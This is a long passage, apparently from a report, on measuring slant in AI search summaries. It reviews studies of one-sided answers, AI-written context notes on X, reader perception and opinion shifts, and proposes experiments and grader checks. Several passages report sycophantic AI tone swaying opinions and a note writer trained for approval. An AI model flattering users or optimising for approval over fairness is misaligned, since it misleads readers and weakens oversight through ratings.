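Naming the kind of conflict between sources is useful and takes little work, but models often get it wrong. The best model chose the correct label for 65.3% of the questions. If a model labels a settled fact as a difference of opinion, this step will produce false balance.

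An answer that draws on many sources can still leave out one side of a debate. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search products on 168 debate questions, including "deep research" modes that read many pages and write long reports. It counted an answer as one-sided only if it had no statement supporting one of the two sides. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers from the deep research modes ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. You.com's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources, and 63.1% of its answers were one-sided.

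Some of this probably began before the writing, because one of the questions, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", invites a one-sided search. The products have also changed since then.

### Three formats

A merged account combines the sources in one voice:

> Eastmere will limit yearly rent increases to 3% in buildings more than fifteen years old. The council passed the rule by seven votes to six.

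A merged account is the best format when the sources agree or their answers fit together, because it is short and readers don't have to work out which side said what. It is the riskiest of the three formats for disputed claims, because the model must either choose one version or obscure the difference. The slanted Eastmere paragraph is mostly a merged account.

Alternatively, the model can write a paragraph for each side:

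> The landlords' association opposes the cap. It expects owners to put off repairs and builders to go elsewhere.
>
> The tenants' union supports the cap. It expects families to stay in homes they would otherwise have to leave.

Giving each side its own paragraph suits questions of value. The balanced answers that won high approval from both sides in the PARETO survey had this form. The paragraphs should be about equally long and use the same verbs. But this format has no natural place for the university review, and it creates false balance on a factual question with a clear answer.

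Attributing each claim and adding the state of the evidence takes more work:

> Eastmere's council voted seven to six to limit yearly rent increases to 3% in buildings more than fifteen years old. The tenants' union expects families to stay in their homes. A university review of other cities supports this, since sitting tenants stayed longer under rent caps. The review also found that fewer homes came up for rent. The landlords' association expects owners to put off repairs, but none of the sources has evidence on that. The review predates the vote, so Eastmere's results may differ.

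This format best suits a dispute that mixes facts and values, because it shows who makes each claim and how far the evidence supports it. Its weakness is that the model has to judge the evidence. If the model misreads the review or overlooks a better one, the error will look like an impartial judgment.

Developers can enforce part of this format automatically. When the retrieved evidence leaves a question open, the prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) requires the model to say that the evidence is unresolved and, where this affects the answer, to name the competing values. A program then rejects any answer that picks a side without listing the open question.

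The third format also needs more space than a merged account, but search products already use about that much. The example has about 85 words, and the AI Overviews in Huang and colleagues' sample averaged 83.

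## Asking readers whether the summary is neutral

The most direct way to test whether web search makes summaries more neutral is to ask people on opposing sides of a dispute. In Eastmere, a researcher could have one model write two summaries of the rent cap dispute, one from the *Courier* report alone and one from all five pages, and ask landlords and tenants how fair each one is. If both groups rated the five-page summary higher, that would be the result supporters of retrieval expect. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, on rent caps or any other dispute.

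*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. Visitors to a website typed in a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and voted for the better one. In one test, both answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, and the researchers switched off the search version's citations so that links would not sway the vote. Neither version had a clear lead overall. Of 544 votes, 143 went to the answer with search, 156 to the answer without it, and 245 were ties. Voters did prefer the search version for factual look-ups.

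These votes show which answer people liked, not which one they found neutral. The answer without search came from the model's memory, not from a single page. Many people on the site wanted help with programming or creative writing, where neutrality hardly matters. Other studies have asked readers about bias more directly, but they compare other kinds of text.

### AI-written context notes on X

The best evidence from real readers comes from context notes on X. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This rule resembles maximum equal approval, so the ratings are a rough test of neutrality, although a reader can also reject a note because it is wrong or pointless.

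In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe an AI note writer that they ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that enough users had flagged as misleading, one model (Grok 4 Fast) searched the web and X for evidence. A second model (GPT-5 mini) decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one in fewer than 280 characters with at least one link. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Raters could tell which notes were written by AI because X labels them.

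| Rater's usual viewpoint | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | AI notes rated not helpful | Human notes rated not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

X infers these viewpoints from how people rated earlier notes, not from their party.

All three groups preferred the AI notes on average, but left and right disagreed more about them. The share of helpful ratings differed between the two sides by 6.5 percentage points for AI notes and 0.6 points for human ones. The human notes would do better if only the gap counted, but the AI notes do better on maximum equal approval because both sides rated them higher.

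The advantage among right-leaning raters is less certain than the table suggests. In another analysis, Li and Bakker scored each rating as 1, 0.5 or 0 and adjusted for some raters being more generous than others. AI notes then scored 0.098 higher than human notes among neutral raters and 0.095 higher among left-leaning ones. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was only 0.012 (0.098 − 0.086), which is close to zero. The percentages in the table give every note equal weight and leave out "somewhat helpful" ratings, which may explain why they show a larger difference.

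The results are similar when the analysis treats viewpoint as a continuous scale. Li and Bakker count anyone beyond 0.15 in either direction as leaning left or right. They estimate that the AI advantage shrinks to zero at about 0.55 on the right but only at about 1.0 on the left, so strongly right-leaning raters may prefer the human notes.

Raters could also choose tags to explain their ratings. The percentages below come from posts that had both kinds of note. Only people who rated a note helpful or somewhat helpful could choose the first two tags, and only people who rated it somewhat helpful or not helpful could choose the others.

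| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Critics were much less likely to call an AI note argumentative or biased, but praise for unbiased language differed only slightly. Complaints about missing points were about equally common, so raters seem to have found the AI notes calmer and better sourced but no more complete. AI notes drew more complaints about being unnecessary, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or a personal opinion literally and corrected it.

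The links partly show the AI writer's better sourcing. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who cited other posts on X far more often (18.7% against 4.2%). Among the links that Li and Bakker could match to a Media Bias/Fact Check rating, the AI writer's sources also scored somewhat higher for factual reporting.

### Why fewer AI notes reached the public

Despite these ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mostly to timing. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and the median was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes. X's formula pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero.

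Two checks support this explanation. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. But among notes with at least ten ratings, X displayed AI notes less often than human ones (18.7% against 20.9%), so support for the explanation depends somewhat on the threshold the researchers chose.

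The advantage is also modest in direct comparisons. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note got the higher rating in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons.

### Why the notes do not isolate the effect of search

Li and Bakker compared an AI writer with human volunteers. The volunteers could also search the web and included links in their notes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. The AI and human notes differed in length, tone, number of links and label as well. Adjusting for length, links, reading difficulty and tone reduced the overall AI advantage only from 0.104 to 0.088, so most of it came from something the researchers did not measure.

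Raters may have been responding to the search instruction, which required the model to cover outlets "across the ideological spectrum (left, center, right)". A typical search product may not have this rule. Li and Bakker did not test a version without the rule, so nobody can tell whether raters responded to the search, the rule or the writing.

The AI writer also avoided the disputes where neutrality is hardest. Its instructions were to skip posts that were mostly opinion and to write only when the evidence clearly showed a post to be false or misleading. It declined 29.0% of posts because they did not seem to need a note and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It might have corrected a post claiming that Eastmere had frozen all rents, but it would probably have skipped one arguing that the rent cap was unfair. The ratings are therefore evidence about short factual corrections, but provide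 little evidence about summaries of a dispute over values.

X's own AI note writer has since become much larger. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people who work on Community Notes for X, reports that in June 2026 the AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It is also no longer late, as its note came first 60% of the time on posts where both it and another writer proposed one.

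These results are harder to interpret as a test of neutrality because the system is trained on the same kind of rating used to measure its success. One of its two writing models was further trained on notes that people had rated helpful. A filter, also trained on past notes, rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After publication, another program monitors the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three if it looks likely to fail. Miller and colleagues designed these steps to save volunteers' time, and they probably do. But a model trained for approval may reflect what raters like as well as what is fair, so its approval rate is no longer an independent check on neutrality.

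People and AI also tend to write notes on different posts. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. A simple comparison of success rates would therefore partly reflect differences between the posts.

### How much slant people see in AI answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers to 30 political questions and asked which way the answers leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the survey collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people on 24 models.

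Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left lean in the models of seven of the eight companies. Party loyalty alone would not explain why Democrats saw bias toward their own side. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, about four times that of Google's, which people rated the most neutral. The PARETO survey later found a similar pattern.

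One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. An answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition because an execution cannot be undone. It did not mention victims' families or the possibility that the penalty deters crime, and readers rated it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, its answer gave strong arguments for both sides and ended by noting that states remain divided.

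Instructing models to be neutral reduced the lean people perceived in their answers, most among Republicans. People also trusted the neutral answers more and were more willing to use the model that wrote them. These answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful".

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the extra arguments and how much from the careful tone. The difference matters for grounded summaries because Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to weigh both sides cannot fully make up for one-sided documents. A summary written under such an instruction might sound balanced enough to satisfy readers who did not know what the search had missed.

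Hall acknowledges that people may find an inaccurate answer neutral or an accurate one biased. The questions mostly concerned values, and the researchers planned to test topics with clearer facts later. The models also seem to have answered without web search, so the survey offers no direct evidence about retrieval. It does show that a short instruction can change how neutral people find an answer when the sources stay the same. If only the grounded summary were written with a neutrality instruction, an experiment comparing it with the single-source summary would measure the effect of the instruction as well as the search.

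### The effect of an AI label

Readers also respond to information outside the text. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether people treat AI as a neutral alternative to partisan news. They showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented Facebook posts, each with a headline, a picture and a source. The source was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News" that supposedly worked without human involvement. The same headline could appear under different sources, so the researchers could separate the effect of the source's name from that of the words. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

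| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the reader's own side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the opposing side | 40% | 42% |

A source that had no effect would score 50%. People trusted the AI source about as little as the other side's outlet. The result was similar for divisive topics, such as abortion, and calmer ones, such as infrastructure, and it held even among people who generally trusted AI. Naming a human author instead of an AI made people 11 percentage points more likely to trust a post.

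The experiment measured trust in headlines, and a person can distrust an AI source without thinking it favours a party. An outlet with no human staff is also an extreme case. *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, a conference paper on a study of 997 participants, found weaker effects. Its preliminary results (2025) show no significant loss of credibility when an article named an AI as author or co-author at the start, but credibility fell when readers learned about the AI only afterwards.

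Listing sources may reduce readers' distrust of AI-generated articles. Toff, a journalism researcher at the University of Minnesota, and a colleague found that readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, but that disclosing the sources used to generate them largely cancelled this effect. More detail does not always help, though. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed explanations of how a newsroom had used AI, but it describes a trade-off between this wish for openness and trust in the article.

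These findings are compatible with the high ratings for AI notes on X, which also had a label. Zoizner and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the name, while on X the words and links differed too. Raters there may have marked AI notes down for the label and still preferred them for their content. A comparison of summaries should therefore give every version the same label, or none.

### The effect of rewriting

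Evidence is mixed on whether readers find a calmer version of the same content fairer, as they should if they judge bias partly by tone. Feroz and Kunst tested two ways of toning down ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning broadcaster. The lighter method only swapped strong words for milder ones, so that Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became his "criticism" of it. The deeper method also changed the framing. One headline had called Trump's order a licence to discriminate, and the new version said it was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

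Among 176 conservative readers, the milder words lowered perceived bias by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. The deeper rewriting lowered it by 0.34 points among conservatives in a later group and raised their trust by 0.37 points. Liberals' trust also rose, by 0.16 points, and they saw no more bias against their own side than before.

However, when other conservatives compared the original and rewritten headlines, they thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of the deeper rewrites, compared with 24% of the word swaps. A summary may seem fairer partly because it no longer makes the author's claim, and a single-source summary that did this would be unfaithful.

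Balanced content can also seem biased if the tone is extreme. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite news articles in four ways, combining a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided framing. About 45 people read each version. Readers perceived more bias in the balanced articles with an extreme tone, which the researchers link to the hostile media effect, a tendency for people on both sides to see balanced coverage as hostile to them. Readers' trust rose modestly when they learned afterwards that an AI had rewritten the article, contrary to the conference paper's finding on late disclosure.

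With 45 people in each group, the study is too small to settle much. A comparison of two groups can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a change of wording. The paper is also inconsistent about its main result. The abstract stresses the harm done by an extreme tone, while the introduction describes the effects of tone as minimal and those of framing as more substantial. Still, the result for balanced articles suggests that a grounded summary quoting the angriest sentence from each side may look more biased to both sides than one that states the same two positions calmly.

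### The effect of visible citations

A grounded summary usually has more links than a single-source one, and people seem to like links whether or not they are relevant. Miroyan and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 votes from their website, where people normally compared two models that could both search the web, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

The researchers then checked about 800 conversations in more detail. A language model compared each claim with the page the answer cited for it and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning the vote, on a scale where zero means no association. Supporting citations scored 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no clear association with the vote.

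Voters thus favored answers with irrelevant links almost as much as those with useful ones, probably because few voters opened the pages. But this is only a correlation. Longer answers also won more often, and answers with many loosely related links may have been more thorough in other ways. Voters were judging overall quality, so their votes are not evidence that irrelevant links make a text seem more neutral.

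On X, human-written context notes with more links got better ratings, but Li and Bakker found almost no such connection for AI-written notes. The volunteers who rate the notes may be less impressed by an extra link than other readers are, because their task is to judge whether a note is well founded.

The effect of citations on readers' ratings is a serious problem for any test of grounded summaries. Suppose Eastmere's residents rate a summary with four links as more neutral than a summary with one. They may have noticed that it includes both campaigns, or the number of links may have influenced them. An experiment has to vary the text and the links separately to distinguish these effects.

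### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would use four versions of a summary about the same dispute:

| | Links hidden | Links shown |
|---|---|---|
| Single-source summary | The text alone | The text with one link |
| Grounded summary | The text alone | The text with several links |

The versions without links show whether readers find the grounded text itself more neutral, while adding the links shows how people would judge it in a real product. If readers rate the grounded summary as more neutral only when its links are visible, they are responding to the appearance of research.

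The same model should write all the texts, with the same instructions about tone and length. For the grounded summary, it should run a real search, because using a balanced set of pages picked by hand would test the model's writing but not its retrieval. Researchers should repeat the search several times, because the same question can bring up different pages.

The choice of the single source matters even more. Tenants would almost certainly rate a summary of the landlords' statement as less neutral than the grounded summary, and landlords might rate it as more neutral, however good the grounded summary is. The *Courier* report is a fairer comparison because a journalist has already tried to include both sides. Researchers could also test summaries of the campaign pages, but they should report those results separately rather than average them with the results for the news report.

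Each reader should rate only one summary of a given dispute. Someone who has read the grounded summary knows what the single-source summary leaves out, so their second rating would partly reflect what they learned from the first text. Showing two texts together also makes readers more alert to differences. When Feroz and Kunst showed conservatives the original and milder headlines side by side, they rated the originals 63.1 for bias and the milder ones 59.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, a reliable difference. Readers who saw one version at a time had not noticed the difference.

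The number of readers depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of readers in each group and d is the difference between groups, measured in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.2, n is 392, or about 400. Four versions and two sides make eight groups, so the experiment needs about 3,200 readers.

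A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is a realistic target. In Feroz and Kunst's preliminary test, trust ratings for the headlines they chose had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so this difference is roughly a third of a point. Their deeper rewriting had an effect of about that size on conservatives.

The same 3,200 readers could answer some questions more precisely than others:

| Question | Groups compared | Smallest difference reliably detected (standard deviations) |
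|---|---|---|
| Does one side prefer one version to another? | 2 groups of 400 | 0.20 |
| Does one side prefer grounded summaries, with and without links combined? | 2 groups of 800 | 0.14 |
| Does grounding help one side more than the other? | 4 groups of 800 | 0.20 |
| Do visible links change the effect of grounding on one side? | 4 groups of 400 | 0.28 |

To detect an effect of 0.20 in the last row, the experiment would need nearly 6,300 readers.

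The study needs more than one dispute, because the result might otherwise depend on a single lucky sentence. With 20 disputes, about 20 people from each side would read each version, which is too few to judge any one summary but enough to compare the methods across all of them. The formula ignores differences between disputes, so the true margin of error would be somewhat larger. The study would need fewer people if each person rated summaries of several disputes, in a different version each time. Feroz and Kunst calculated that 170 people rating ten headlines each would be enough for their first experiment.

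Researchers should sort readers by their position on the dispute rather than their general politics, since a conservative tenant may well support the rent cap. They should mainly ask readers whether the summary presents their own side fairly, then ask the same about the other side. Asking whether they trust the summary would also measure their feelings about AI. If both sides rate the search-based summary higher than the single-source one, it is probably more neutral. If landlords rate it higher and tenants rate it lower, the search has probably shifted the slant instead of reducing it.

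Another version could give the grounded text links to irrelevant pages. This would show whether readers give higher ratings because the sources support the text or only because it has links. It would need 800 more people, and the researchers would have to tell them about the false links afterwards.

Simulated readers would be far cheaper than real ones, but they are not yet a substitute. Feroz and Kunst repeated their experiments with language models playing each participant. All six models reported that the milder words had clearly reduced bias, although the difference was not significant among the human participants. Three of the six also predicted that liberals would react badly to the deeper rewriting, but the liberal participants did not.

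## Testing for slant that readers do not notice

Even a well-designed survey of readers can fail to detect slant caused by missing sources, because readers cannot see what the search missed. A resident who has never heard of the tenants' union post may rate a summary without it as neutral. Asking people on both sides helps, since active union members would probably notice the omission. But neither side will notice that the university review is missing if neither knows it exists.

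People also notice slant against them more readily than slant in their favour. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), participants used an AI search system that agreed with their view, disagreed with it or was neutral. They then rated its bias on a scale where 3 meant neutral and higher numbers meant a lean towards their own view. The average rating was 3.28 for the agreeing system, 3.05 for the neutral one and 2.64 for the disagreeing one. Only the disagreeing system's rating differed reliably from the neutral one's. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a similar result for chatbots in general. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased.

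### Three experiments on opinion

Researchers can also measure slant without relying on readers to notice it. They randomly assign people to read texts with different slants and compare their opinions afterwards. Three recent experiments took this approach.

| Topic | Comparison | Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | Grounded text? | Did readers notice the slant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debated health issues | One-sided AI summary or no summary | +0.25 and −0.27 | Partly: the model wrote from search results that the researchers had prepared | Not asked |
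| Two historical events | GPT-4o's account or Wikipedia's | 0.14 | Probably not | No measure reported |
| Ranked-choice voting | Search results for or against it | "Strong", with no figure in the abstract | Yes | No measure in the abstract |

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the health experiment, described in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They are a different team from the one that audited Google's AI Overviews. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those results under instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw only the results.

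On a six-point scale, attitudes averaged 3.43 in the control group, 3.81 among people who saw a summary of benefits and 3.05 among those who saw a summary of harms. Summaries of benefits shifted attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations, which puts the average person in that group above about 60% of the control group. Summaries of harms also shifted intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and policy views by 0.23, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

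These shifts occurred even though the opposing evidence was on the same page and the summaries added no new information. Retrieval cannot explain them, because everyone had the same balanced results. The slant came entirely from the instruction to the model, so the experiment shows that one-sided writing can cause such shifts even when the sources are balanced. However, participants could not click on the results, and some might have corrected their first impression by reading further.

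Xu, Dash and colleagues asked participants who had read the summary how much they trusted it, but not whether it seemed one-sided. Trust did not differ significantly between the two versions, so a trust rating would not have shown which way a summary leaned. About 20% of all participants were wrong about whether the page had contained an AI summary, but excluding them did not change the main results.

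The history experiment tested the effect of a slant that nobody had asked for. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Each person read either Wikipedia accounts or one of three kinds of GPT-4o account (default, liberal or conservative). All the accounts were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

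| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default account had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks, because Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. A further statistical check moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect within each group. The result also shows only that GPT-4o's account led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, not which account was closer to neutral.

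Shu and colleagues describe no search step, so GPT-4o probably wrote from model memory. The experiment therefore shows how a model's own slant can affect readers, but not whether retrieved pages would have reduced that slant.

The third experiment is closest to a real grounded summary. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint from August, studied opinions on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants used an AI system whose search results favoured or opposed the method, and whose tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering). The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes. Sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own, so testing only the sources would miss part of the influence.

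The preprint builds on older research into ordinary search. *The Answer Bot Effect* (Epstein and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 report that found biased search rankings could shift people's voting preferences without their knowledge, by up to 80% in some demographic groups.

Slant appears to matter most on unfamiliar subjects. Prior exposure to ranked-choice voting protected participants from both effects, and the health summaries about benefits were more persuasive to people who knew less about the issue. Shu and colleagues chose obscure events for this reason. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell expected no effect for events like the September 11 attacks, because most people already have firm views on them. The evidence on trust is less consistent. People who trusted AI more were generally more swayed by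 the health summaries, but trust in AI made participants in the voting experiment less susceptible to biased content.

### Why a change of opinion does not prove slant

Readers may change their minds because they have learned something. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas before the 2024 US election. Those who used the chatbot rated its information as unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters, neither of which is evidence of a partisan slant.

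A useful experiment compares two texts that should have the same effect. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, compared a chatbot that had access to California's official voter guide with a traditional digital guide. The chatbot made people better at answering detailed questions but had no clear effect on the direction of their votes, as we would expect if a model conveys fixed material without adding a slant.

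Knowledge is another separate outcome. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK, in which talking to an AI increased political knowledge across different issues, models and prompts. Readers can gain knowledge from a slanted summary, because they can learn four true facts that all favour landlords.

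### Changing one thing at a time

Opinion experiments are slow and expensive, and they seldom show which step caused the slant. A developer can find that out by testing the system directly. Stanford FSI, an institute for international studies, describes research on AI voting advice by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki, who suggest that the information a system can retrieve may shape its advice as much as its training does. If so, replacing the model would leave much of the problem unsolved.

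The first test gives the complete system two opposite wordings of a question and lets it search freely. Three more tests each change one part and hold the others constant.

| Test | Change | Keep the same | A difference means that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The question | The pages, their order and the model | The model follows the user's framing when it writes |
| Sources | The pages | The question and the model | The slant of the pages reaches the summary |
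| Model | The model | The question, the pages and their order | At least one of the models adds a lean of its own |

To hold the sources constant, the tester saves the text of the pages, turns off web search and gives the model that text in every run. The tester also keeps the instructions the same and starts each run in a new chat with saved memories turned off, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

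During the free searches, the tester should record every query and every page the system displays. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* describes a project that does this with ChatGPT, examining the queries and web addresses it produces in search mode. The stated reason is that testing only the final answers depends on finding a true neutral centre, which may not exist.

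Before running anything, the tester should also use pages found by hand to list the main arguments on each side. Without that list, the tester, like the readers, will not notice when the system never retrieves an argument, because it will be missing from every version.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester in Eastmere asks a system both "Why will the rent cap hurt Eastmere?" and "Why will the rent cap help Eastmere?" As before, slant scores run from −1 (for the tenants) to +1 (for the landlords). The numbers are invented, and each is an average over many runs.

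| | "Hurt" question | "Help" question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System searches freely | +0.30 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Same five pages every time | +0.08 | −0.06 | 0.14 |

Fixing the sources reduces the 0.55 gap by 0.41, so about three quarters of the effect of wording came through retrieval. The rest arose in the writing, because the model still saw the user's question. The two free-search scores average +0.025, so reporting only their average would have hidden the effect.

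The 75% figure assumes that the five fixed pages are a fair stand-in for whatever the system would normally find. If they all favoured one side, the model might have little material with which to follow the user's framing, and the gap of 0.14 would be too small. The tester can check this by saving the pages from both free searches and giving each set to the model with each question:

| Question given to the model | Pages found for "hurt" | Pages found for "help" | Effect of the pages |
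|---|---|---|---|
| "Hurt" | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| "Help" | +0.19 | −0.25 | 0.44 |

Changing the pages while keeping the question shifts the score by 0.42 on average, or about 76% of the full gap. The two methods give similar results, so the estimate does not depend much on the choice of the five pages. If the results had differed widely, the tester should have reported a range.

The tester should repair the query step first, because the question's wording affects the search mainly through the queries that the model writes. The tester can check the records to see whether the model searched for "rent freeze repairs" after one question and "rent protection families" after the other. If the queries were the same, the model must have picked different pages from similar results, and page selection needs the repair instead. After rewording the queries or searching for both sides, the tester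 should repeat the free-search test. A fall in the gap from 0.55 to around 0.14 would confirm that the queries were the problem.

Testing a second model on a neutral question and the same five pages is a separate check of how much slant each model adds. If the first model scores +0.01 and the second −0.12, the second adds more slant towards the tenants. Switching models would then make the average worse, regardless of its effect on the gap.

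### How many runs

Because search results and summaries both vary between runs, a single run of each version is nearly worthless. If individual scores have a standard deviation of s, the margin of error for the gap between two averages of n runs each is

1.96 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

With s = 0.15, the margins are:

| Runs of each question | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.42 |
| 5 | ±0.19 |
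| 20 | ±0.09 |
| 80 | ±0.05 |

Five runs of each question would detect the gap of 0.55, but the gap of 0.14 could easily be chance with so few runs. Twenty runs would detect both. The tester should run the versions in mixed order over the same few days, because a product or the web may change if the "hurt" questions are run on Monday and the "help" questions on Friday.

For a general claim about a product, it is better to test thirty disputes twenty times each than one dispute six hundred times.

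### Scoring slant with a language model

The Eastmere example needs 80 scored summaries for the first table alone if the tester runs each version twenty times. Most testers would give the scoring to a language model, usually called a grader. The grader can count how many of the prepared arguments for each side appear in a summary, or rate the summary as a whole. Either way, the grader may have its own slant and may share it with the model it is grading.

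Some grader errors matter less in this kind of test. If a grader scores every summary 0.10 too high, both ends of the gap shift equally and it stays at 0.55. If the grader halves every score, both gaps shrink, but retrieval still accounts for three quarters of the difference. A grader that calls every mildly slanted text neutral distorts the result more. It might score +0.08 and −0.06 as zero, and retrieval would then appear to account for the whole gap and the writing step for none of it.

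Two graders can also apply different standards while following the same instructions. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade pairs of answers to opposite political requests, and checked a sample with GPT-5. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, or when one side's answer was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. A model's score could therefore change when a developer switches graders, even if its answers stay the same.

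High agreement between graders is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, but most pairs fell into the same category, "even-handed". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two model graders had a kappa of 0.55, which implies that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance alone. Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The models were more consistent than the people, but that could be because the models share a mistake.

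An easy first check uses texts with a known difference. The tester takes a balanced summary of the rent cap dispute and deletes one argument for the tenants, then a second. The score should move towards the landlords each time. Deleting the landlords' arguments instead should move it towards the tenants by similar amounts. A grader that fails this check responds to tone and misses omissions, which readers cannot see.

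The second check needs people from both sides. Landlords and tenants should read all five pages first, so that they know what a summary could have included, and then score about 60 summaries that cover the full range of the grader's scores. They should not see the question, the model's name or the grader's score. The tester then compares the grader with each side separately, as in this invented result:

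| Who scored the 60 summaries | Average slant |
|---|---|
| Landlords | −0.08 |
| Tenants | +0.16 |
| Midpoint of the two sides | +0.04 |
| Grader | +0.15 |

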